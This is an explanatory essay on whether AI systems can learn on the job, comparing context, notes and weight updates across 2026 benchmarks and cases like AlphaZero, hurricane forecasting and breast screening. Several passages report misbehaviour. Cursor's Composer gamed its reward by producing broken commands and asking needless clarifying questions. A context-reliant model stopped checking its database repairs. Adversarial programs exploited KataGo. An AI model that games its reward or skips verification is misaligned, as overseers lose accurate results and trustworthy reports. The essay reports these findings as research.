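Older versions of this idea worked less well because developers had trained the model to predict text with its weights fixed. Tandon and colleagues instead have the model update itself during its original training, and they adjust its starting weights so that it predicts better after those updates. Like Javed, they think a network should learn how to learn before anyone uses it.

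The 3-billion-weight model predicted the next token in texts of 128,000 tokens better than a standard model did, and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was very poor at recalling details. It retrieved a passkey hidden in a long text 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard model. Such an AI might absorb how the garden centre works but forget the reference number of its tax agreement. Human advisers forget such things too, so they look in the file. The experiments started every text from the same weights, so they didn't test whether learning could build up over months.

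Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes updating different parts of a network at different speeds. In its prototype, Hope, fast parts handle the immediate context and slower ones store more stable patterns. IBM reports that Hope outperformed a standard model on tests of language and common sense, though Goodhart said the results don't solve forgetting.

*Nested Learning* describes forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to give up some old information to make room for new. This seems to conflict with Sutton's view that forgetting is curable, but the two may be describing different cases. The two-weight network had room for the lesson it forgot, and a better algorithm could have preserved it, whereas no algorithm could fit ten unrelated rules into two weights.

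### Context and weights compared

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested learning through context and learning through weight updates on the same tasks, using a model with 9 billion weights. For context, the model could read its successful past attempts, while for weight updates, reinforcement learning changed a small set of weights added to the model. The 109 tasks came from four settings: fixing a code library, using apps to organise files, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and repairing database queries. The model did the tasks in each setting one after another, and the researchers scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from them, so any gain over the frozen model came from earlier tasks.

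| Tasks solved (%) | Code | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

On average, the gain from context was about 2.5 times the gain from weight updates, and using both added only another 2.2 points. A form of self-distillation, another kind of weight update that trained the model using its own attempts, lowered the average to 27.1% when used alone.

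The model that relied on context also took shortcuts. It stopped looking up things it had already seen, which saved time, but on the database tasks it increasingly submitted repairs without running a query to check them. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of this checking. The last task in one sequence of app tasks was to split an electricity bill between roommates. With context alone, the model checked its payment requests in 6% of attempts and succeeded in 10 out of 16. With reinforcement learning added, it checked them in 44% and succeeded every time. An AI that remembered the garden centre's rule might also stop checking that the agreement was still in force.

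These results favour context for short sequences, but no setting had more than 44 tasks. In the longest sequence, the database work, weight updates did about as well as context. Context could lose its advantage as work accumulates, but one setting is too little evidence to tell.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) gave models three unrelated subjects to learn in a row: tool use, finance and biology. One of its eight methods repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. Performance on the finance questions rose by almost 40% while the method worked on them, then fell nearly all the way back after it moved on to biology. An adapted form of self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. But the rewritten instructions had to serve every subject at once, whereas a tax AI could keep a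 separate file for each client. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a single, constantly revised set of instructions than against a well-organised collection of notes.

The same study used monthly copies of Wikipedia to test whether models could replace facts that had changed, as the AI would have to if the garden centre's agreement ended. Models trained with reinforcement learning adapted best, although unreliable rewards could mislead them. Models trained with self-distillation had trouble replacing the old facts, perhaps because the researchers' version of the method used the previous model as the teacher, which would tend to return the student to its old answers. The original method might do better, since its teacher sees the new answer. A rule kept in a note would be easier to replace, because someone could edit the note.

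### Do the weights have to change?

Javed accepts that an agent can keep some of what it learns in its context, but thinks its weights must be able to change too. Sutton's reason is that a language model forms its concepts by changing its weights during training, and he doesn't want that to happen only once. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed gave the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn by watching their feet. The brain has to replace a way of walking that worked for decades, and a written reminder to look down wouldn't be enough. This is a good argument about skills that take practice, but it is much less convincing about the garden centre's rule, which anyone can follow after reading one sentence.

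In his 2026 essay at Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel doubts that relying on context is enough, partly because of how people learn. He argues that people compress their experience instead of keeping an ever-growing record of it, and that this helps them generalise. An adviser who could recall every line of every return she had prepared might still not see what the risky ones had in common. Patel also thinks AI companies are wasting a great deal of useful experience. He estimates that 30–50% of their computing power goes to running models for users, and says that this work currently does little to improve the models.

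But an AI can compress its experience by writing notes. A line about the garden centre can replace a whole conversation. At 200 tokens a day, 250 working days a year, forty years of notes would come to 2 million tokens. That is only about twice what commercial models commonly accept at once, and the AI could leave most of the notes in files until it needed them. Developers could train models to write better notes by rewarding those that helped on later tasks. Each new model could also inherit its predecessor's notes, while changes to the old model's weights would not carry over directly. Greenblatt's confidence in the volume of ordinary training is another reason to think that AI could become very capable without changing its weights on the job.

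Notes are least suitable for the tacit knowledge Polanyi described. After preparing ten thousand returns, a tax adviser may sense that a set of accounts is wrong before she can explain why. If a model already has good judgement in a field from its original training, notes about particular clients and workplaces might be enough for it to overtake a veteran. But if that judgement comes only from doing the work, notes probably won't be enough, and the model's weights will have to change.

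However, they may not have to change on the job. If the firm agreed, the developer could train its next model on a year of returns and corrections, and that model could have better judgement from its first day. The firm would wait months for the improvement and might have to share it with competitors, but the improvement would still come from experience. To measure how much the firm's records helped, the developer would have to train another copy of the new model without them, because a newer model might be better at tax for other reasons.

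## Do current AI systems improve with experience?

Current AI systems often do better on a task when they can draw on earlier ones, but the measured improvements are modest and vary a lot between kinds of work. The best evidence comes from experiments published in 2026. Several of them use a frozen control like the tax firm's, in which the AI's memory is wiped before each task, and measure the gain from experience as how much better the AI does when it keeps its memory. The models' weights stayed fixed in all of these experiments, so the AI could store what it learned only in its context, notes or files.

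### Six kinds of work

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on six series of tasks, ranging from fixing software bugs to playing poker. Each series has a hidden pattern that a model can't have learned in training but can work out from earlier tasks. Two or three specialists checked that the work in each series was realistic and that experience should help.

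In one series, the AI answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and a correct answer scores:

score = 1 − (queries used ÷ 15)

A wrong answer scores 0. The database is deliberately confusing. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments, and a column called "vrf" shows whether a purchase was verified. An AI that has already learned this can count the verified electronics purchases with one query and score 0.93, while one starting fresh might need three queries and score 0.80.

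After question 20, the database changes and some of what the AI has learned becomes wrong. Researchers call this concept drift. For example, updated electronics prices appear in a new column, but the old column still has the old prices. An AI that relies on its memory can run a query without errors and still get the wrong answer.

The six series use different scales, so Asawa and colleagues express each gain as a share of the improvement that was available:

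normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

Suppose an AI scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0. It gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. An AI that went from 0.80 to 0.85 would also have a gain of 25%, so the figure measures how much a system learned but not how good it is.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, achieved the best average gain, 25.4%, by simply keeping all its earlier work in its context. The table applies the formula to the scores Asawa and colleagues report for this system in each series.

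| Series | Tasks | What experience can teach | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a furniture chain's sales | 12 | How demand grows in each city | 71% |
| Querying a database | 40 | Its naming, units and gaps | 25% |
| Finding free radio channels | 90 | Which transmitters exist, even when silent | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in two programs | 19 | Where things are in the code | 23% |
| Estimating survival from an invented disease | 20 | How patients' traits affect survival | 7% |
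| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed habits | 3% |

The sales forecasts raise the average a lot. The other five series average 16%, and the gains in the last two are too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the gain in sales forecasting may come from having more data. Each year, the AI received only one store's sales for the previous year, so the copy without memory had far less data. A real company would keep its old sales figures, and a newly hired forecaster could read them on the first day.

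On the other hand, a gain of 100% was impossible, because a perfect score in the database series would mean answering all 40 questions correctly without running a single query. Mirtaheri and colleagues measured a similar gain from context on other tasks, 29% when normalised in the same way.

One common mistake was to give too much weight to the latest result. In the sales series, an AI decided that it had forecast too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year for the next five years. When that proved too low, it predicted that sales would rise from 321 to 580. It had several years of evidence about demand in New York, but it based each new forecast on the most recent year.

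In the disease series, an AI had useful notes but didn't apply them. By the fifteenth study, it had seen evidence from earlier studies about traits that the new one didn't record. But it decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups didn't apply to the new study and gave all of them the same estimate. To benefit from its stored experience, the AI also had to recognise when it was relevant.

### Do memory systems help?

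Asawa and colleagues also tested software that manages an AI's memory. With a notepad, the model keeps its own notes and reads them at each step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten that seem most relevant. ACE maintains a playbook and updates it after each task. The table shows average gains for the three models tested both with and without such software.

| Model | Plain context | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
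|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested | not tested |

They conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. It did in most of these comparisons, and ACE cost more than three times as much to run as plain context with the same model. But Mem0 matched plain context on gain, with lower overall scores, and Gemini gained slightly more with the notepad. The margins of error are also wide, about nine points either way for GPT-5.4 with plain context. The results are stronger evidence that these memory systems added little than that they do harm in general.

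Memory systems can make performance worse in some cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 115 big blinds (the larger of poker's two compulsory bets) over 120 hands with a notepad, but 317 with no memory. Yet in the sales series, the notepad gave the same model the largest gain of any system. So a firm can't safely assume that a memory system that works for one job will work for another.

Some of the gains also disappeared when conditions changed. Asawa and colleagues looked separately at the first task after each change, when the AI has only its older experience to go on. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context both gained almost nothing on those first tasks. Most of their improvement came from seeing the same conditions repeatedly. That would be a weakness in a job where unusual cases matter most.

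The short series favour plain context because an AI can keep all or most of its history in context when there are at most 120 tasks, which it couldn't do with a forty-year career. A good memory system might do better than plain context as the history grows. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test any method that changes the model's weights, so their results don't test Sutton's claim that changing the weights is the only real kind of continual learning.

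### Faster, but not always better

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on machine-learning research problems, such as building a program to forecast traffic. The agents worked through series of three to five related problems, usually with 30 minutes per problem. One version of each agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier problems, while the other started each problem without them.

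All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, agents with experience scored an average of 24.0 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the same agents without it. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with experience. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, finished slightly worse on average with experience than without it.

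Much of the early lead may come from getting started faster. An agent scores zero until it submits something that works, and with experience two of the agents reached that point about nine minutes sooner. Reusing old code could explain much of this, so Qin and colleagues also compared agents that received relevant lessons from earlier problems with agents that received shuffled lessons or none. The relevant lessons changed how the agents began and what they tried, but they didn't consistently improve the final result.

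The results partly support Yu Su's idea that an intelligent novice loses time searching, but here the novice usually caught up within half an hour. It could do so because the agents were free to test any number of ideas on practice data before choosing one. Experience should matter more in jobs where people can't try things out first, so this experiment may understate its value there. A tax adviser, for example, can't submit twenty versions of a return to see which one the authority accepts.

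The results for individual agents are uncertain because Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the comparison three times with GPT-5.6-Sol, the agent's gain on their main measure of speed varied by up to 7.1 points, more than its average gain of 6.1. The pattern across all five agents is more reliable. Qin and colleagues also describe AgentCL, a 2026 benchmark by Shu and colleagues. It uses controlled series of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test AI memory and whether agents can combine what they learned on different tasks.

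### Learning from examples and explanations

*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses mystery stories to test whether an AI can learn to ask better questions. The AI reads the start of a strange story and can ask up to 20 questions to work out the explanation. Another AI acts as the host and gives yes-or-no or very short answers. The AI attempts each story both with no earlier experience and with records of six other stories, including their solutions. Scores are out of 100.

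| Model | No earlier stories | Six earlier stories | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.6 | 44.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.5 | 37.1 | 12.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.2 | 36.3 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 9.4 | 15.3 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.4 | 18.5 | −3.8 |

Only Qwen's gain is clearly larger than chance would explain, and its size is uncertain because there were just seven stories. Qwen could also have improved much further, since it scored about 86 when it could read a complete set of good questions and answers about the story it was working on.

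Qwen learned the most, but Gemini still had the highest score, so an employer who cared only about results would choose Gemini.

A second experiment tested how much an AI learns from being told the right answer. The AI first attempted a computational problem, then received either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code. It was then tested on the same kind of problem with new inputs. Qwen solved 94% of the new versions after getting the explanation and code, but only 6% after getting just the answer. All seven models did better with the explanation and code, by 32 to 90 percentage points.

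The explanation may have taught the models less than this suggests, because they could adapt the code without understanding it. But the low scores after seeing only the answer count against the idea that AI can learn a profession from outcomes. A tax authority that rejects a return may not even give the right answer, whereas the partner's comment about the garden centre gave both a correction and a reason. AlphaZero learned from results alone, but over millions of games. When current models have only one or two examples, they seem to depend heavily on someone explaining what to do.

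Cheng and colleagues also had models run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. In the version without unexpected incidents, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished $495 ahead, though its running profit had averaged −$10 over the year. It may have learned to run the business better, but the test had no copy without experience for comparison, so luck or a change in demand could also explain the recovery.

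### A second attempt at the same job

*Continual Learning Bench* covers six kinds of work, while *Continual Learning Exam* covers 89 professional roles in fields including finance, healthcare and law. More than 50 specialists wrote its 120 tasks, each of which has five levels that the AI must pass in order. In one task, a company's chip uses an old version of a processor design. The AI works out which later bug fixes affect the chip, measures the effect of one bug, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the chip's security, and writes a notice for customers about chips already on sale. The later levels build on its earlier findings.

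To pass a level, an AI has to produce work that meets every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one attempt at each. In a separate run, where it received feedback after a failed attempt and could try once more, it passed 47.7% and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across the 17 systems tested, the median rise between the two runs was 5.3 percentage points.

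This rise comes from a hint and a second attempt at the same level, so it does not show that the systems learned from one task to the next. Even without a hint, a second attempt would sometimes succeed by luck. If a partner sends back a draft tax return with the note "look again at the income section" and the AI then gets it right, the partner still doesn't know whether the next client's return will be better.

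The systems could keep notes throughout all 120 tasks in both runs, so comparing the runs can't show whether the notes helped. The paper explains that to find out, researchers would need to repeat the test with the AI's memory reset before each task, but it doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't give scores for people doing the same work, so 47.7% could be well below what a professional would achieve or close to it.

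Another pattern in the results could be mistaken for learning. After the feedback run, the median chance of passing the next level was 55% for tasks where the AI had passed level one and 80% for tasks where it had passed level four. The AI had more experience of a task by its fifth level, but the tasks that reached that level were also the ones it was best at. A tax firm would see the same pattern if it gave an adviser more work from a client only when the previous return had gone well.

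The completion rates are somewhat uncertain because another AI marks the work. In a check of 60 submissions, it disagreed with people on only 23 of 732 checklist items (3%), but a single wrong mark can make a level count as failed.

### Twelve hours on one problem

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the technology company ByteDance, measures improvement over a much longer attempt at a single problem. Its 134 tasks include writing large programs, proving theorems and preparing legal or financial documents. Human experts take an average of 57 hours to complete one. AI agents worked on each task for 12 hours, testing their work and submitting versions for feedback. Claude Opus 4.8 did best. Its average score rose from 39.0 out of 100 after two hours to 45.7 after four and 51.3 after 12.

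The average best score so far follows a curve with this formula:

S(t) = M ÷ (1 + (h ÷ t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, M is the score that the curve approaches, h is the time to reach half of M, and β sets how steep the rise is. If M is 60, h is one hour and β is 1, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and about 55 after twelve. The score rises by 8 points between the second and fourth hours, but by only about 7 over the next eight hours. People who practise a task also see shrinking returns, although a different formula describes their progress.

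The curve fits the averages of all five models almost perfectly, and it also fits longer runs of up to 72 hours on some of the tasks. Progress on individual tasks is much less smooth. In one run, an agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions, but only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Many of its improvements came in jumps after it found the main source of error.

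A best score can only go up, so it would rise even if an agent kept guessing and learned nothing. To check for this, the ByteDance researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, it worked continuously. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best one counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so luck with repeated attempts can't explain all of the improvement.

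But the continuous runs kept their unfinished work as well as their lessons, so the 6.9-point difference measures the value of both together. A programmer who had to delete her code every two hours would get less done in a day, whether or not she was learning. The difference also comes from continuing with one problem, while a veteran's main advantage is applying what she learned from earlier cases to a new one.

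Having more of the earlier work in context also helped. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a context of one million tokens than with one of 200,000, and 4.4 points higher after twelve hours. Both versions could save notes and files, so doing so did not fully make up for the smaller context.

### Are newer models better learners?

The models in *Continual Learning Bench* date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones might learn more from the same tasks. *EdgeBench* has the strongest evidence that newer models tend to improve more with experience. The researchers picked 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts had similar scores, averaging about 7 points, and measured how much each model improved over the next two hours. The improvement grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Across the leading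 models, it doubled roughly every three months.

Choosing tasks with similar starting scores helps separate learning from what the models already knew, but not completely. A model that knows more about chemistry may fail its first attempt at a chemistry problem and still make better use of the feedback. Scores also can't exceed 100, so the improvement on these tasks can't keep doubling for long.

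Other comparisons show less progress. *Continual Learning Exam* tested three successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash with the same harness. With feedback and a second attempt, version 3.6 passed 23.5% of levels, 3.7 passed 33.7%, and 3.8 passed 30.7%. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with plain context, while Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model, gained 25.4%, though the margins of error overlap.

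These results don't necessarily conflict. A newer model may be better at working through one difficult problem for hours without being better at recognising that a lesson from last week's problem applies to today's. *EdgeBench* mainly tests the first ability, while a veteran relies heavily on the second.

### How the predictions are doing

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be satisfactorily solved in 2026. Whether he is right depends on what counts as satisfactory. Several systems already retain some useful lessons and do better on later tasks, using fixed weights and a record of their earlier work. But the published experiments don't show that anyone has built a system that improves steadily at a job, as a good new employee would. The best average gain in *Continual Learning Bench* was a quarter of the possible gain. In Qin and colleagues'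 experiment, most of the advantage had disappeared by the deadline.

However, the year isn't over, and AI companies may have unpublished methods. These experiments also didn't test methods that change the model's weights, which many researchers consider the most promising. If Sutton's proposed solution to forgetting works, we will learn little about later systems from testing today's fixed-weight ones.

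Patel's forecast of a 50% chance that AI will learn like a human in any white-collar job by 2032 is harder to check this early. These results don't show that he is too pessimistic, and the mistakes with the bed frames and the patient groups resemble his complaints about models that lose the point of an earlier lesson. But he was comparing AI with people, and Asawa and colleagues don't report how people do on their six series. Someone who spent a day with the Amazon database might gain 60% of the available improvement, or less than the AI did.

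The experiments are also much shorter than the six months that Patel imagined giving an AI video editor. The longest runs in *EdgeBench* lasted 72 hours, and the best system in *Continual Learning Exam* worked for about 59 hours on all 120 tasks combined. If an AI kept improving through six months of real editing work, and by the end did much better than a copy whose memory was wiped every morning, that would be good evidence that 2032 is too late an estimate.

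## Where has learning from results already beaten experienced people?

The experiments gave language models at most 120 tasks in a row to learn from. Other AI systems have learned from millions of games or decades of records, and in a few fields they now do better than experienced people. Nearly all of them did all their learning before release, so they are much better evidence that a machine can surpass human experts by learning from results than that it can do so by learning on the job.

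### Board games

AlphaZero began by playing random moves, with no knowledge of the game except its rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained separate copies of it for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Each copy learned only by playing itself.

AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability, p. It also produces an estimate, v, of how the game will end, where 1 is a win and −1 is a loss. The program uses both to guide a search through likely continuations, and the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

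loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × ln(p) + c × (sum of squared weights)

Here z is the result, π is the share of the search that went to each move, and c is a small constant that discourages large weights. Suppose the network's estimate in some position is 0.6, but AlphaZero then loses. The first term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. If it had won, the term would be 0.16. Training therefore lowers the estimate for similar positions after a loss. The second term moves the network's first guess towards the moves the search explored most, much as the teacher in self-distillation corrects the student.

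AlphaZero, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games, overtook the champion shogi program, Elmo, in under two hours of training and the champion chess program, Stockfish, in four. The fully trained versions then played 100-game matches against each program.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

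These opponents were programs, but similar programs had already beaten the best human players. A computer first defeated the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving over the next twenty years. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching far fewer positions, 80,000 a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it also independently discovered the 12 most popular openings in human chess, which players had developed over generations.

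AlphaZero needed far more games than any person could play, but it could play them quickly, and the rules determined each result beyond dispute. Its network changed throughout training but did not need to learn during the matches, so a copy frozen after training would have played just as well.

### How weak play can beat a strong program

A program can win almost all its ordinary games and still have a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders that a competent human player would be unlikely to make. Human experts learned the method and consistently beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked against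 other superhuman Go programs.

An obvious remedy is to let the program learn from its defeats, but Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences:

- They trained the program on positions that people had constructed to expose the weakness.
- They trained attackers and defenders against each other over repeated rounds.
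- They changed the design of the neural network.

Some of these defences stopped the attacks researchers already knew about, but newly trained attackers beat every defence. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one. The defender got plenty of relevant experience from the repeated rounds, but it did not learn anything general enough to protect it.

KataGo's results against ordinary opponents gave little warning of this. A tax AI could have a similar blind spot. It might get 99% of its returns accepted but approve an absurd deduction whenever a client describes it in a certain way. If one client found that wording, others could use it on every copy of the AI. Most clients can't practise against the AI as often as they like, as the Go attackers could, but fraudsters and opposing lawyers do look for weaknesses. Where an AI faces such people, its average score on ordinary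 cases is not enough to show that it is as reliable as a veteran.

### Weather forecasts

Traditional weather models solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move, while newer AI models learn from past weather. One record they can use, ERA5, combines more than 50 years of observations with physics, according to slides by Pinnington (2026) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that a model learns by predicting the next state of the atmosphere in the record from the one before. To forecast several days ahead, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

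ECMWF put its own AI model, AIFS, into daily use in February 2025. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that its medium-range errors are typically 5–15% lower than those of ECMWF's physics model. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the centre still needs the physics model for fine detail because that model uses a 9 km grid, while AIFS uses a 31 km grid.

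That comparison is between two kinds of software, but hurricane forecasts let us compare software with people. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center issue an official forecast every six hours, and the center later scores it against what the storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts for 2025 with those of an AI model from Google DeepMind. The table shows the average error in each one's forecasts of the storm's position, in nautical miles.

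| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, AI | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The AI's three-day forecasts in the Atlantic had an error 18% smaller than the specialists'. The specialists were better at forecasting wind speed. They beat the AI at every lead time in the eastern Pacific, and in the Atlantic the AI was slightly ahead only from 36 to 60 hours.

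The Atlantic comparison included 103 three-day forecasts, but they covered at most 11 storms, and forecasts of the same storm tend to be wrong in similar ways. One season is therefore weak evidence, but a second has made the AI's lead in predicting position more convincing. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results up to 6 September 2026 from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the AI's position errors were up to 30% lower than the official ones at five days. The two were about equally accurate on wind speed.

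The specialists could often see the AI's forecasts before issuing their own, although some AI models weren't reliably available on time in 2025. So the AI predicted position more accurately than experts who had some access to its forecasts, which is close to comparing an AI with a veteran who also uses AI. But the scores are for the center as a whole and don't show how its most experienced forecasters would have done individually.

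The forecast with the smallest average error may not be the most useful one. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a forecast that doesn't swing every six hours, so the center deliberately accepts some extra error to keep its forecasts steady, which explains part of the specialists' disadvantage. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the AI had the smaller average error, but its predicted track jumped around far more. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, Dan Brown of the center points out that specialists also study live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure.

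An Atlantic forecaster would see about 560 named storms in forty years, at the recent average of 14 a year. DeepMind's model learned from a worldwide database of past cyclones as well as general weather data, according to the abstract quoted by Human Progress. Kate Musgrave, who analyses AI forecasts at Colorado State University, told KIOS in *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) that earlier AI models had predicted hurricanes' paths well but not their strength. She credits DeepMind's improvement to the added data on how past hurricanes developed. The success also depends on earlier human science, because physics models helped create the records the AI learned from.

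These AI models use new observations for each forecast, but their weights change only when developers train a new version. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes one such version, which improved rainfall forecasts by building in physical constraints. In October 2025, ECMWF's technical advisers noted a small fall in the skill of AIFS and several similar models over the previous 12 months. That might mean the models' training was becoming outdated, or just that the year's weather was harder to predict.

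The center's HCCA system is simpler but comes closer to learning while in use. It combines forecasts from several models, taking account of how each has performed and correcting for its usual errors. Local 10 reports that HCCA makes these corrections in real time and predicted wind speed most successfully in 2026. It learns how far to trust each model's forecasts, which is part of what an experienced specialist does, but it doesn't learn how hurricanes work.

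### Screening for breast cancer

The best evidence from medicine is MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast screening that included 105,934 women in Sweden. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, as Lund University explains, an AI system gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas. Intelligibberish's *AI Mammography Detects 9% More Breast Cancers in Landmark Trial* (2026) reports that the system had learned from more than 200,000 scans.

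*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports early results in which the AI group's radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers. But some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always better for patients. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one.

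The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the standard group had 1.76 (HealthDay, 2026). That is 12% fewer, but with about 53,000 women in each group it amounts to roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial aimed to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Standard screening caught 73.8% of the cancers. Screening with AI caught a larger share, and epocrates reports that this difference was statistically significant. Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, so the AI group did not achieve this by giving more healthy women a false alarm.

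The trial shows that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as pairs of radiologists without it, and with much less work. It doesn't show that AI alone would do better than a radiologist, or how either would compare with a radiologist who has forty years of experience.

Results arrive slowly in this field. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the figures for interval cancers came out in January 2026. An AI that had to learn from its own missed cancers might wait two years to find out about each one. The system in the trial avoided this wait by learning from existing scans before the trial began.

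### Code completion

Cursor's autocomplete model does learn in use. It suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

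0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets a higher average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor sends an updated model to its users, collects their responses and uses them for the next round of training. Releasing the model and gathering the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours each round.

The model that came out of this process made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of programming. The main improvement was that the model interrupted users less with unwanted suggestions, which is useful but doesn't make it a better programmer.

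Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version every five hours. Cursor compared old and new versions by giving them to different users, which serves much the same purpose as a frozen control. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often. These gains are modest, and Cursor measured them itself. It did not compare Composer with experienced programmers.

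Composer also learned to get better rewards without doing better work. Cursor discarded attempts in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so it learned to avoid a penalty by producing a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and corrected the reward.

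The coding tool Cursor gets a lot of feedback within hours, but users' reactions are a less reliable guide to good work than the result of a chess game or the path of a hurricane. A programmer may accept code that contains a bug and find it only six months later. Similarly, a tax AI rewarded for satisfying clients might learn to give them whatever advice they wanted to hear.

### How far the successes extend

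AlphaZero and the weather models had plenty of reliable results to learn from. The mammography system learned from a large collection of scans, and later diagnoses showed whether screening had missed a cancer. Fast results mattered most for AlphaZero and Cursor's models, which learned from their own actions. The two-year wait for interval cancers didn't prevent the mammography system from learning from old scans, but it does slow down learning from new cases and checking that the system works.

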